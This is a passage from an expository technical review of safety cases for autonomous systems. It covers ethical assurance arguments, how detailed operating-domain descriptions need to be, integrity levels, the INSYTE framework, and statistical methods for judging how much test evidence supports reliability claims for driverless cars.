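Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, combine PRAISE with the York group's engineering methods. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it covers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, and integrated because it connects the social, ethical and technical parts. It is grounded because it follows established safety practice, such as requiring more evidence where the risk is greater.

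The ethical argument from PRAISE is at the top. Below it, a system safety case built with SACE supports the claim that the machine's physical risks are tolerable. That safety case relies on AMLAS cases for the learned components.

In the example, the affected groups might agree that pedestrian deaths must not exceed 25 a year. That limit becomes part of the definition of "sufficiently safe" in the system safety case. The system team then works out how reliably the cars must stop for people at night, and the component team turns that into a limit on how many people the detector may miss. If tests show that there would still be 35 deaths a year with the best available detector, the teams can't relax the limit themselves and must either change the cars or go back to the groups that agreed to 25.

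This link is probably BIG's main contribution, since it supplies the level of acceptable risk that SACE and AMLAS leave open. But the engineers might meet the limit of 25 by keeping the cars away from crowded streets. If those streets are in poorer districts, the cars would be safe enough but the service would be less fair. Someone therefore has to check the finished design against the original agreement as well as the limit.

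BIG also covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A team can derive a pedestrian detector's requirements from what the car must do because the detector has one task, but a general-purpose model can do many things its developers never intended, in settings they may not know about. Habli and colleagues therefore focus particularly on new hazardous behaviour that emerges from advanced capabilities, but still address it within a safety case for the wider system. If a hospital robot used a language model to interpret spoken requests, its team would need to consider the model's dangerous capabilities as well as what the robot could do on the ward.

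Other researchers have focused more on the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes strong interest since 2024 in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. For example, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted a template for arguing that a model can't carry out certain cyberattacks. Such an argument could support part of a BIG case but wouldn't show that the hospital robot is safe around patients.

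### Whether engineering evidence can support an ethical claim

Critics can object that even if tests show that the cars will kill 40 pedestrians a year, they can't establish that this number is fair. An assurance case makes this easy to overlook. A GSN diagram uses the same circle symbol for the minutes of a meeting cited to support "The distribution of risk is equitable" as for a log of 1,000 braking trials cited to support "The car stops within 8 metres".

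Luke Munn, whom Porter and colleagues answer, makes the related complaint that ethical principles are meaningless because they leave disputed terms vague, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them.

Porter and colleagues reply that safety is already an ethical concern, because avoiding harm is one. This is a good reply, since every criterion in the table above contains a value judgement, such as how much to pay to prevent a death or whether to count pedestrians separately. An engineer who rejects ethical claims on principle would also have to stop calling systems "acceptably safe" and could report only measurements such as stopping distances and crash rates.

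Evidence can also support the factual parts of an ethical argument. The claim "The cars are unfair to people who never ride" depends on how many such people there are and how much their risk rises, both of which can be measured. The value judgement is a separate premise, which people can debate and reject. PRAISE makes this premise explicit in the argument, and Porter and colleagues intend the pattern to support human judgement, not replace it.

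The PRAISE paper's answer to Munn is only partly convincing. It defines its terms and provides a place to discuss conflicts between principles, which deals with some of the vagueness. It also predicts that regulators will take up ethical frameworks, which would make the frameworks harder to ignore. But if regulators don't require a PRAISE case, a company with something to hide can choose not to write one.

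### Who should judge the trade-offs

Even a well-constructed argument may be suspect if the developer writes it. The car company profits if the cars go on sale, and it could choose the baseline, which groups count as affected and who represents them. Its cars would fail on positive risk balance if compared with the newest cars, but the company could make the same cars pass by comparing them with today's drivers instead.

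This problem also arises outside ethics. *Is it safe enough?* notes that people who use a risk matrix, a common chart that sorts risks by probability and severity, set its values themselves. In the 2019 white paper, whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on whether the company developing the system accepts it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* says such definitions seem to give developers an "outsized vote", though the definitions also mention legal and social criteria.

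Porter and colleagues warn that self-interested parties with "the most powerful voices and the deepest pockets" could dominate the discussion. They doubt that real negotiators could follow Rawls's proposal to choose principles as if they didn't know their own place in society. They recommend a mixed team that adequately represents the most vulnerable groups, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept. If powerful parties dominated anyway, the others could reasonably reject the result, so the top claim would fail.

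These safeguards help, but the company may still choose and pay the ethicist, and it can call an objection unreasonable. The claim fails only if someone with authority agrees that the objection was reasonable. A stronger reply is to have a public body decide. In Britain, for instance, ministers propose the safety standard and Parliament must approve it.

Public bodies have interests too. The UK government wants automated vehicles on the road soon, and industry respondents told it that a higher standard would be unrealistic. The government also can't judge a trade-off without information that mostly comes from the developer, such as what a thermal camera costs and how many deaths it would prevent. So the developer probably has to prepare the matrices, but it shouldn't have the final say on whether the pedestrians' share of the risk is acceptable. In the example, a regulator could require separate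 figures for pedestrians and ask an independent engineer to check the camera's price.

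## How detailed the description and the argument need to be

In the previous example, the same automated cars looked acceptable when the regulator counted all deaths together, but much less so when it counted pedestrian deaths separately. Anyone writing a safety case constantly has to choose a level of detail in this way, deciding which differences to record and which to ignore.

### Four kinds of detail

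Someone who calls a safety case "detailed" could mean any of four things. For the office delivery robot, the extremes might look like this:

| Kind of detail | A little | A lot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the operating domain | "Corridors, doors and people" | The material of every door, the light level in lux, the ages of the people |
| Breakdown of requirements | "The robot stops before it touches anyone" | Separate time limits for the scanner, the software and the brakes |
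| Prescription in the guidance | "Show that the robot can stop" | "Run 200 trials with this dummy on these floors" |
| Writing out of the argument | "The trials show that the robot is safe" | Every claim, side-claim and assumption, with a reason for each step |

A methodology can be detailed in some respects and sparse in others. SACE prescribes 31 activities, but Hawkins and colleagues give its top-level argument only in general form and expect teams to write a more detailed one. McDermid and colleagues think that generic frameworks such as the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidelines generally don't provide objective criteria for judging compliance. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, similarly say that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers of AI for cars must achieve but not how to verify it. They add that SACE encourages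 teams to cover a range of scenarios in simulation but gives little guidance on how to do so.

A stricter requirement can reduce the need for a detailed description. The team behind the shuttle in the town square listed children separately from adults because a child might run into the shuttle's path, and required the shuttle to slow to 2 metres per second near children. If the shuttle never went faster than that, the team could perhaps go back to a single entry for "people", though journeys would take about twice as long.

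Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse with a floor robot, a ceiling-mounted robot and four automated vehicles. Researchers used software to monitor one property, the distance between the ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator. If that robot always keeps far enough away, its safety case needs much less detail about what the operator might be doing.

Prescriptive guidance can also shorten the argument. If a standard requires 200 braking trials with a particular dummy, its committee has presumably already debated the number and the dummy, whereas a developer working to an open objective has to justify both choices in its own argument.

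These savings have limits because three kinds of detail may grow together. Splitting "people" into two entries, for example, often adds a requirement, several tests and a few more claims. A well-written argument also can't make up for an operating domain that leaves out the glass doors.

### Describing the operating domain

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues give an example close to the glass doors, an office robot whose operating domain includes "doors". Some sensors, such as laser scanners, can't detect a translucent door, so the description should also specify what the doors are made of. In the Assurance 2.0 example, a reviewer had to challenge the finished argument to find the problem. A more detailed description might have exposed it before anyone chose a scanner.

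Hawkins and colleagues warn that a coarse description can miss differences that affect safety, while a very fine one produces too many combinations to analyse. In SACE's argument pattern, the team claims that the operating domain specifies each element "to an appropriate level of detail". The right level depends on the system and its setting, so the team has to justify its choice.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as a description becomes more detailed. If ten attributes describe the office robot's surroundings, there are 59,049 combinations (3¹⁰) when each attribute has three possible values and 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) when each has four. At one minute per combination, a simulator would take about 41 days to run the smaller set and about two years to run the larger one.

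Adding even one distinction can double the total number of combinations. An attribute that records only whether people are present has two values, but if the team separates children from adults, it has four (nobody, adults only, children only, or both).

### Keeping the combinations under control

One response is combinatorial coverage, in which testers include every combination of a few attributes at a time instead of all ten. To cover pairs, they need at least one test for each pairing of values, such as a glass door with a wet floor and a glass door with a dry floor. Each test covers 45 pairs, so about 30 well-chosen tests can cover every pair when each attribute has four values.

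Those tests could still miss a danger that arises only when three things coincide. Any three attributes have 64 combinations of values (4³), and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them. Such dangers are realistic because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, an obstacle in one position may cause a hazard only if other obstacles are in particular places too. The team could cover every set of three attributes instead, which would take more tests, but neither approach would cover an attribute missing from the list.

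Another response is abstraction, which means treating several situations as one. Hodge and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the robot approaches a door". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a door open 0 to 90 degrees and a robot moving at up to 1 metre per second. A concrete scenario gives every attribute a value, such as a door open 65 degrees and a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second. The team can base its argument on functional and logical scenarios, but it has to run its tests on concrete ones.

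Abstraction is safe only if the situations in a group don't differ in ways that affect how the system performs. The robot's ultrasonic sensor detected closed glass doors reliably but sometimes missed half-open ones at an angle. A team that grouped them all as "glass doors" and tested only closed ones would not have found the problem.

A causal model can help the team decide which attributes to combine. In a structural causal model, an equation specifies how each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. Analysts can use these equations to work out what would happen if they changed one of the causes, as well as which things tend to occur together. For example, the robot might miss more obstacles in the evening because cleaners leave shiny buckets in the corridor. The description would then need to include the buckets. Recording light levels in detail would not help, because the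 robot's laser scanner works in the dark.

Causal links can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose the robot's detection depends on the lighting, the door material and the door's angle, while its braking depends on the floor surface and the load. With four values each, these five attributes have 1,024 combinations, but the team could test detection with 64 combinations and braking with 16, or 80 in all. These 80 tests are not enough if the model omits a link. For example, if a wet floor reflects the laser, it affects detection as well as braking, and the 64 detection tests won't reveal this unless the team happens to vary the floor.

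*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes using such models to describe operating conditions. The models combine fixed rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that people can interpret and software can check. They also cover conditions inside the system, so a model could include a dirty sensor as well as rain and low sun. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving, and intend it to help close the semantic gap in those requirements. The University of York explains that models built for prediction and planning need further features in safety-critical systems, such as explicit assumptions and operational boundaries.

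Others work backwards from possible failures. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, to select the operating conditions that matter. *AV-SLAF* combines hazard analysis with a model of the vehicle's internal algorithms. For autonomous port vehicles, this produced 84 pairs, each made up of a system weakness and a condition that triggers it. A team can examine 84 pairs one by one, but not a million combinations. However, the list depends on the analysts knowing how the system might fail, which is hardest for learned components.

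### Grading rigour by risk

A function whose failure could kill someone deserves more scrutiny than one whose failure would only be annoying. Many standards use integrity levels, which are grades based largely on the harm or risk that a failure could cause, and set more demanding requirements for higher grades. ISO 26262 has four grades for cars, from A to D. In the office robot, the braking software would get a higher grade than the software that greets people by name.

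DO-178C has five levels. The table shows how many objectives a team must meet at each level, and how many of those require someone independent to check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | With independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
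| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives is a rough guide to rigour. Level B has only two fewer objectives than Level A, but far fewer of them require independence. The number drops sharply at Level D, where teams still test the software against its high-level requirements but have no objectives for reviewing the source code. So the level partly determines how far a team must document and check the breakdown of requirements.

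Integrity levels are a sensible way to direct effort, but they can't determine how finely to describe the operating domain, because they depend on that description. If the shuttle's team lists only "people", it may never identify "detect a child about to run" as a separate function and so never assign it a level. The levels also reflect the consequences of failure more than the difficulty of assurance. Two braking systems could have the same level even though one works in a fenced yard and the other in a crowded market.

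### INSYTE: which systems need more detail

A classification framework from York could help with that second problem. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the results on a chart with eight axes. This allows 6⁸, or 1,679,616, different patterns, whereas the familiar "levels of autonomy" place each system on a single scale.

The table applies their level descriptions to two imaginary machines, a robot that carries crates along marked warehouse aisles and a city robotaxi. The ratings are illustrative, and another team might rate the machines slightly differently.

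| Dimension | Warehouse robot | City robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: working without explicit instructions | 1: mostly written rules, with a learned crate detector | 3: mostly learned from labelled data |
| Adaptiveness: coping with uncertainty and change | 1: waits or reroutes if a crate blocks an aisle | 4: anticipates many foreseen changes, such as roadworks |
| Breadth: range of tasks | 1: carries crates of different sizes | 3: several tasks, such as driving and parking, with variations |
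| Depth: complexity of tasks | 1: a few routine steps | 4: many steps, most of them complex |
| Environmental diversity | 2: crates, shelves and a few workers, who interact little | 5: no limit to what it might meet |
| Environmental dynamism | 2: stock moves fairly often but slowly | 5: frequent, fast changes |
| Independence from intervention | 3: staff help only with extended operation | 4: needs help occasionally |
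| Independence from oversight | 4: managers audit its records every month | 2: a remote worker checks on it when it sends an alert |

Because the robotaxi has two ratings of five for its environment, its team should probably put much of its effort into describing the operating domain and covering combinations of conditions. The team also needs detailed requirements on the training data because the robotaxi's behaviour is learned. The warehouse robot needs less detail on its environment and training data, but it rates higher on independence from oversight. Since nobody is watching it, its safety case should explain in some detail how it detects its own faults and how it responds. A single scale of autonomy would not show that the two systems need detail in different places.

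Porter and colleagues had 16 people try INSYTE on systems including robotaxis and medical robots. Fifteen thought it could be useful in their work, and the sixteenth thought it would suit regulators and standards bodies better than an AI software company. One evaluator from the car industry suggested using it like an integrity level, so that standards could set stricter development and testing requirements for more critical systems. Another evaluator noted that it could reveal bad combinations, such as a rigidly specified system in a rapidly changing environment. The questionnaire covered how easy and useful people found the framework, not whether two teams would rate the same system the same way. Some evaluators found it hard to choose between adjacent levels, and Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one when in doubt, to avoid underestimating the risk.

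INSYTE has two limitations as a guide to how much detail is needed. None of its dimensions measures how much harm the system could do, so a 2-tonne forklift and a 5-kilogram crate carrier could have identical patterns. Adding up the ratings would also be misleading, although Porter and colleagues suggest that patterns could contribute to an overall risk score. The robotaxi's ratings total 30 and those of the other machine discussed earlier total 15, but this doesn't mean that the robotaxi is twice as risky or needs twice as much documentation. A team would do better to use an integrity level for the severity of harm and INSYTE for the difficulty of showing that the system avoids it.

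The other limitation is that Porter and colleagues define the two environmental dimensions only by what the system can perceive. If an office robot's scanner can't detect glass, the glass doors don't count, which could lower the rating. A safety team should rate everything that is actually in the corridor, including objects the robot can't detect, because it often hits those.

### A rule for when to stop

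Neither integrity levels nor INSYTE determines whether a particular detail belongs in the case. A simple rule could be to include a detail if it could change a safety decision, such as which requirement, part or test to choose, what limits to set on the operating domain, or whether to deploy the system.

The difference between glass and wooden doors passes this test because it determines whether the office robot needs an ultrasonic sensor, but the difference between oak and pine doors probably doesn't. Children and adults need separate entries for a shuttle that travels at 4 metres per second, but perhaps not for one limited to 2. So a distinction can matter for one design and not for another, even in the same square.

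The same rule applies to requirements and arguments. A team can stop dividing a requirement once it can test the requirement directly and dividing it further wouldn't change what anyone builds, buys or checks. The team should write out a step in the argument if a reviewer who rejected that step would reach a different verdict.

Applying the rule to one attribute at a time is risky. The shuttle has to detect people at least 7 metres ahead. Suppose it detects them at 12 metres in bright sun and at 9 metres under heavy cloud. Both distances are sufficient, so the team merges the two conditions into "daylight". But rain shortens the distance by 3 metres, to 9 metres in bright sun and 6 metres under heavy cloud. The distinction between sun and cloud therefore affects whether the team should run the shuttle in the rain. Before merging two values, the team should check that the system still has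 enough margin under the worst plausible combination of other conditions.

With that precaution, the rule can save a lot of work. If it allowed the office robot's team to cut each of the ten attributes from four values to two, the number of combinations would fall from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

The obvious objection is that nobody can know in advance which distinctions will matter. A team unaware that lasers pass through glass has no reason to record what the doors are made of. And if "could change a safety decision" means any imaginable change, the rule excludes almost nothing. The team would even have to record whether a door is oak or pine, in case the two reflect sound slightly differently.

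The best reply is that the first choice of detail is provisional. Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to expand or reduce the description of the operating domain as they learn about the system's design, limitations and possible failures. The team should therefore record why it merged two values and what would make it reconsider. For instance, it might record that it treats all closed doors alike because the ultrasonic sensor detects every kind in the building, and that it will reconsider if anyone replaces the sensor or installs a new type of door.

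The tests should also vary more than the description does. If the case has a single entry for "doors", the team can pick doors at random instead of using the one outside its workshop. If one door in ten is glass, the chance that 50 random picks include no glass door is about 0.5%. The robot would probably hit one during testing, and the team would then know to give glass doors a separate entry.

Software can take this search further. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to generate difficult layouts for a robot and another to critique them, then run the layouts in a simulator. The software generates more layouts similar to those that caused problems, along with some very different ones, and a later analysis groups the results to find the conditions behind the failures. This could reveal distinctions the team never considered. But if the simulator assumes that every door blocks lasers,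 testing more layouts would never expose the problem with glass.

So the rule still holds, but the objection limits where it applies. Learning from operation is acceptable when a mistake would dent a bucket, but much less so when it would injure a child. Where the harm could be serious, a plausible suspicion should be enough to keep a distinction until tests show that the team can safely drop it. A team also can't use the rule to decide when to stop seeking defeaters, because it applies only to distinctions somebody has already noticed.

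### Just enough formality

The fourth kind of detail is how fully the team writes out the argument, and the team also has to decide how formal to make it. Prose is easy to write but can hide gaps. Software can check the logic of a completely formal argument, but few engineers can write one, and many important claims don't translate well into symbols. In *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures*, Viger and colleagues (2020) look for a way to make an argument's structure rigorous without turning the whole case into a mathematical proof.

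Suppose the office robot's team splits the claim "The robot detects people in all lighting" into one claim for light above 200 lux and another for light below 50 lux. In prose, these might appear as "normal lighting" and "near darkness", and a reader could easily assume they cover all lighting. Once the team writes the limits as numbers, software can find the gap between 50 and 200 lux. The team doesn't need to formalise what it means to detect a person, because the mistake is in how it split the claim.

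The same check can't show that the robot detects people below 50 lux, because the evidence for that comes from the trials. Formality is therefore most useful where an argument divides a claim into parts or calculates one number from others, and much less useful for claims such as "The trial dummy resembles a person closely enough".

Writing out more of an argument can also make it harder to review. Suppose a case has 60 claims, three of which rest on weak reasoning. A reviewer with time to examine 60 claims properly will examine all three. If the developer adds 540 claims that nobody would dispute and the reviewer picks 60 of the 600 at random, the chance of examining at least one weak claim is about 27%. The developer may have added the material in good faith, or to fill in the headings of a template. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft was bulky, but its reasoning was still weak.

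A good reviewer would look for the claims on which the verdict depends, rather than choosing claims at random. The developer can make these easier to find by marking each major claim with the decision it supports and moving routine records to an appendix. For the office robot, the claim "The scanner detects every door in the building" would have a note that the speed limit depends on it. The serial numbers of the door hinges could go in the appendix, though it would be better to omit them.

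## How much evidence is enough

Some claims in a safety case are about how rarely something goes wrong, and a reviewer has to judge whether the team has tested enough to support them. For a driverless car, the most obvious evidence is a long drive without a collision, and a short calculation shows how long that drive must be.

### Three times the target distance

Suppose a maker wants to show that its car has no more than one collision per 3.85 million km on German roads. If *p* is the chance of a collision in any one kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. The maker needs a drive so long that a car which only just missed the target would complete it without a collision at most 5% of the time:

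e^(−n ÷ 3.85 million) ≤ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *n* must be at least three times 3.85 million, or about 11.5 million km. The same multiple applies to any rare event at 95% confidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives this multiple in a similar way and shows that 99.99% confidence takes about 9.2 times the target distance.

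The 95% means that a car that missed the target would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes meets the target. A car that meets the target can also fail the test. A car twice as safe as the target would have at least one collision during the 11.5 million km about 78% of the time, and a car ten times as safe would have one about 26% of the time. If the maker planned a test that allowed one collision, the car would need to drive about 18 million km.

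Deaths are much rarer than collisions. The table applies the same multiple to the German accident rates for 2019 listed in *Driving to Safety*.

| Event | Average distance between events | Distance needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crash | 0.28 million km | 0.84 million km |
| Injury | 1.95 million km | 5.8 million km |
| Collision, at the maker's target | 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km |
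| Death | 250 million km | 750 million km |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take about 17 years to cover 750 million km. Even that distance would show only that the cars were about as safe as today's traffic.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to test the perception software this way. In their cheapest case, people label one image for every 10 metres driven, the cars have to be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of the remaining deaths. The test would need 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of these inputs are rough guesses, but even without the tenfold safety margin, labelling would cost over €100 billion.

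### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that each kilometre is an independent trial with the same chance of a collision. A fleet that repeatedly drives the same few streets violates this assumption. If every combination of road, traffic and weather appears ten times in the log with the same outcome each time, the 11.5 million km count as only 1.15 million independent km and support a claim of one collision per 0.38 million km, a tenth of the target distance.

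The software also has to stay the same. A retrained detector may miss people the old one found, so strictly the count goes back to zero with every update. The maker could argue that a change to the parking software doesn't affect driving on motorways, but then the claim depends on that argument as well as on the distance. BMW's engineers reduce the problem by recording the raw sensor data from their experiments and running each new version of the software on it. This works well for checking whether the software detects an obstacle, but less well for checking how the car drives, because the other road users in a recording can't react to a new manoeuvre.

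Finally, the test roads must resemble the roads customers will use. German motorways had 1.1 deaths per billion km in 2019, compared with 4.0 on all roads, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. A fleet that stayed on motorways could match human drivers' death rate there and still appear almost four times as safe as the national average. The maker has to compare the cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road, or test them on the mix of roads in their operating domain.

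### Ways of needing less driving

Near misses are much more common than collisions, and analysts can learn from them using extreme value theory. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For cars, an analyst might use the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

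Suppose that in a million kilometres a car has 1,000 encounters in which this time falls below 1.5 seconds, 100 in which it falls below 1 second, and 10 in which it falls below half a second. Each half-second reduction cuts the number to a tenth, so the pattern suggests one encounter in which the time reaches zero, which is a collision. The analyst can therefore estimate the collision rate before any collision occurs.

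In practice, analysts fit a curve to the most extreme encounters. Under fairly general conditions, the share of them that go beyond a high threshold by more than *y* is approximately:

(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ sets its shape. The tenfold pattern corresponds to a ξ very close to zero. If ξ were 0.1 and σ stayed the same, the curve would predict about five collisions per million kilometres instead of one. The analyst has to estimate ξ from the few closest encounters, so the result can be quite uncertain.

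The method also assumes that near misses and collisions have similar causes. A car that brakes late for pedestrians will have many near misses before it hits anyone. But a car that doesn't detect people in dark coats at all may hit one without having a near miss first.

Conservative Bayesian inference instead takes into account what the maker knew before the drive. Suppose a review of the design and the safety case leaves an assessor 90% confident that the car is at least ten times safer than the target. The assessor doesn't have to describe the other 10% in any detail, because the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that judgement. It treats a good car as exactly ten times safer than the target and a bad car as only just missing the target, since driving is least likely to expose a bad car of that kind.

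A good car of this kind has a 92% chance of driving 3.2 million km without a collision, and a bad one has a 44% chance. If the car does so, the odds that it is good rise from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, which is 95%. The prior argument has reduced the necessary distance from 11.5 million km to 3.2 million. An assessor who started at 80% would need 6.7 million km, and one who started at 50% would need 12.6 million, which is more than the simple calculation requires. (The two kinds of 95% also mean different things, since this one is a probability that the car meets the target.)

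The saving therefore depends on whether the assessor's 90% confidence, which is a judgement, was justified. The saving is also too small to make up for how rarely deaths occur. With the same prior confidence, the maker would still need over 200 million km of driving to support a claim of one death per 250 million km.

Simulation is much cheaper, but the results apply to the simulated world. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe tests of an autonomous golf cart in a simulator and on rollers in a laboratory. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory:

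- The vision software often failed to recognise a picture of a car on a panel, and in many cases labelled the panel a bed.
- After a single mistaken command to brake, the cart always came to a complete stop before it could speed up again.
- The laser scanner sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, although it was supposed to act as a safety monitor there.

The panel had a lot of white space around the car, so the laboratory probably caused some of the trouble. The simulator also ran slightly slower than real time, and its timing varied between runs, so the team couldn't repeat a test exactly. A developer who wants credit for a million simulated kilometres could run a few hundred of the same scenarios on a track and check that the car fails in the same places.

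### BMW's three sensors

Another way to reduce the test driving needed is to build a car with several sensors, test each one separately, and calculate how often they would fail together. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety through test driving alone.

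In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. An error by one sensor therefore can't stop the car unnecessarily or cause a collision. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's chance of a miss as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no recorded misses isn't treated as perfect. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

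The car fails to brake if any two sensors miss at once. If the misses are independent, the chance is the sum for the three possible pairs, with a tiny correction for the cases in which all three miss:

(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1,002² ≈ 0.000011

That is about one failure in 91,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would require roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure. Werling and colleagues therefore conclude that the design and its assumptions reduce the data needed by a factor of 100. They warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in the numbers, so the factor of 100 illustrates the method and isn't a measured reduction for BMW's car.

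Most of the reduction in testing comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, low sun and heavy spray cause two of the sensors to fail together. The car would then fail about ten times as often as predicted. The 1,000 test encounters probably wouldn't reveal this, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would include those conditions.

According to a formula from Gottschalk and colleagues, two detectors that each miss with probability *p*, and whose misses have correlation ρ, both miss with a probability of about ρp + p². When *p* is 0.002, two independent detectors both miss 4 times in a million. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to 24 times in a million. In BMW's example, the same correlation between each pair of sensors would cut the saving from a factor of about 100 to between 15 and 30, depending on how often all three miss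 together.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the networks on different images lowered the correlation most, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Both networks in a pair received the same picture, so a camera and a radar may well be less correlated. But proving by counting that a correlation is low enough to give the full saving takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

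So the case for independence has to come largely from engineering knowledge, such as that fog affects a camera more than a radar. But Werling and colleagues point out that radars and laser scanners can both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, and that rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles while lengthening the distance it needs to stop. Their framework includes such shared causes in the model, and keeps even a weak one if it affects several sensors.

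They also show that choosing experiments well can matter more than running more of them. In an example with artificial data, a team studies how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. It first runs 100 experiments, changing one factor at a time, and concludes that the vehicle's angle probably doesn't matter. It then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each. These 96 experiments show that the angle does matter, but only when the car is travelling fast.

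Staging rare events also saves driving. If a dangerous situation occurs once every 10,000 km, a fleet would have to drive 10 million km to meet it 1,000 times, but a team can re-enact it 1,000 times on a test track. The team has to estimate separately how often the situation occurs on real roads.

### Wrong labels and unrepresentative tests

A large number of tests can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a pedestrian detector must be right at least 98% of the time, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. The team can then be 95% confident that the detector would be right on more than 99.4% of images, but only for images similar to those tested.

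A reviewer then checks 1,000 of the labels and finds 3 wrong. A wrong label can hide a failure. If a labeller overlooked a child behind a bin and marked the image "no pedestrian", a detector that also misses her will pass. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) cautiously assumes that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure. On that basis, the 40,000 tests contain about 120 more failures, and the pass rate falls to 99.2%. With only 3 errors to generalise from, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be as high as 0.78%, which would reduce the pass rate to 98.7%, still enough to meet the detector's target.

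A label error rate of 0.3% is fairly good. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that 0.15% of the labels are wrong in a standard test set of handwritten digits, 0.54% in one of small photographs and 2.9% in one of film reviews. If 2.9% of the labels were wrong here, the detector's pass rate could be as low as 96.6%.

The reviewer also notices that only 400 of the 40,000 images show dusk. The detector failed on 60 of these, a success rate of 85%, compared with 99.6% on the rest. If a tenth of real encounters happen at dusk, its overall success rate would be about 98.2%, which is still above the target. But subtracting 0.3 percentage points for wrong labels leaves 97.9%, and subtracting 0.78 leaves 97.4%. Neither the dusk failures nor the wrong labels would put the detector below the target alone, but together they do. The team would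 learn more from 2,000 new dusk images with carefully checked labels than from another 40,000 images like the first.

Subjective logic keeps such doubts visible by expressing an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *CUBICS* (2026) cites a proposal by Herd and Burton to use it to work out what machine-learning metrics contribute to safety. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

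The uncertainty is so small because the formula accounts only for the number of tests. The analysts therefore add more uncertainty for doubts about data quality, but someone has to decide how much. For the pedestrian detector, suppose the team reserves 2% for such doubts and counts half of that as success. The expected success rate is then 98.5%, which meets the target. If the team reserves 4%, the rate is 97.5% and the detector misses the target. Subjective logic shows that the result depends on this choice, but the team still has to justify the percentage it chooses.

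### Numbers for a whole argument

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the top claim of a safety case from the confidence in everything below it. The confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0, by contrast, apply to single pieces of evidence.

In a Bayesian network, each claim has a probability that depends on the claims beneath it. For the office delivery robot, a team might be 95% confident that the scanner detects people and 99% confident that the brakes work. If these claims are independent, there is a 94% chance that both are true. The team might give the robot a 98% chance of stopping in time if both are true and a 5% chance otherwise. The team's overall confidence that the robot stops in time is then about 92%. The network can also include shared causes, such as a low battery that affects both the scanner and the brakes.

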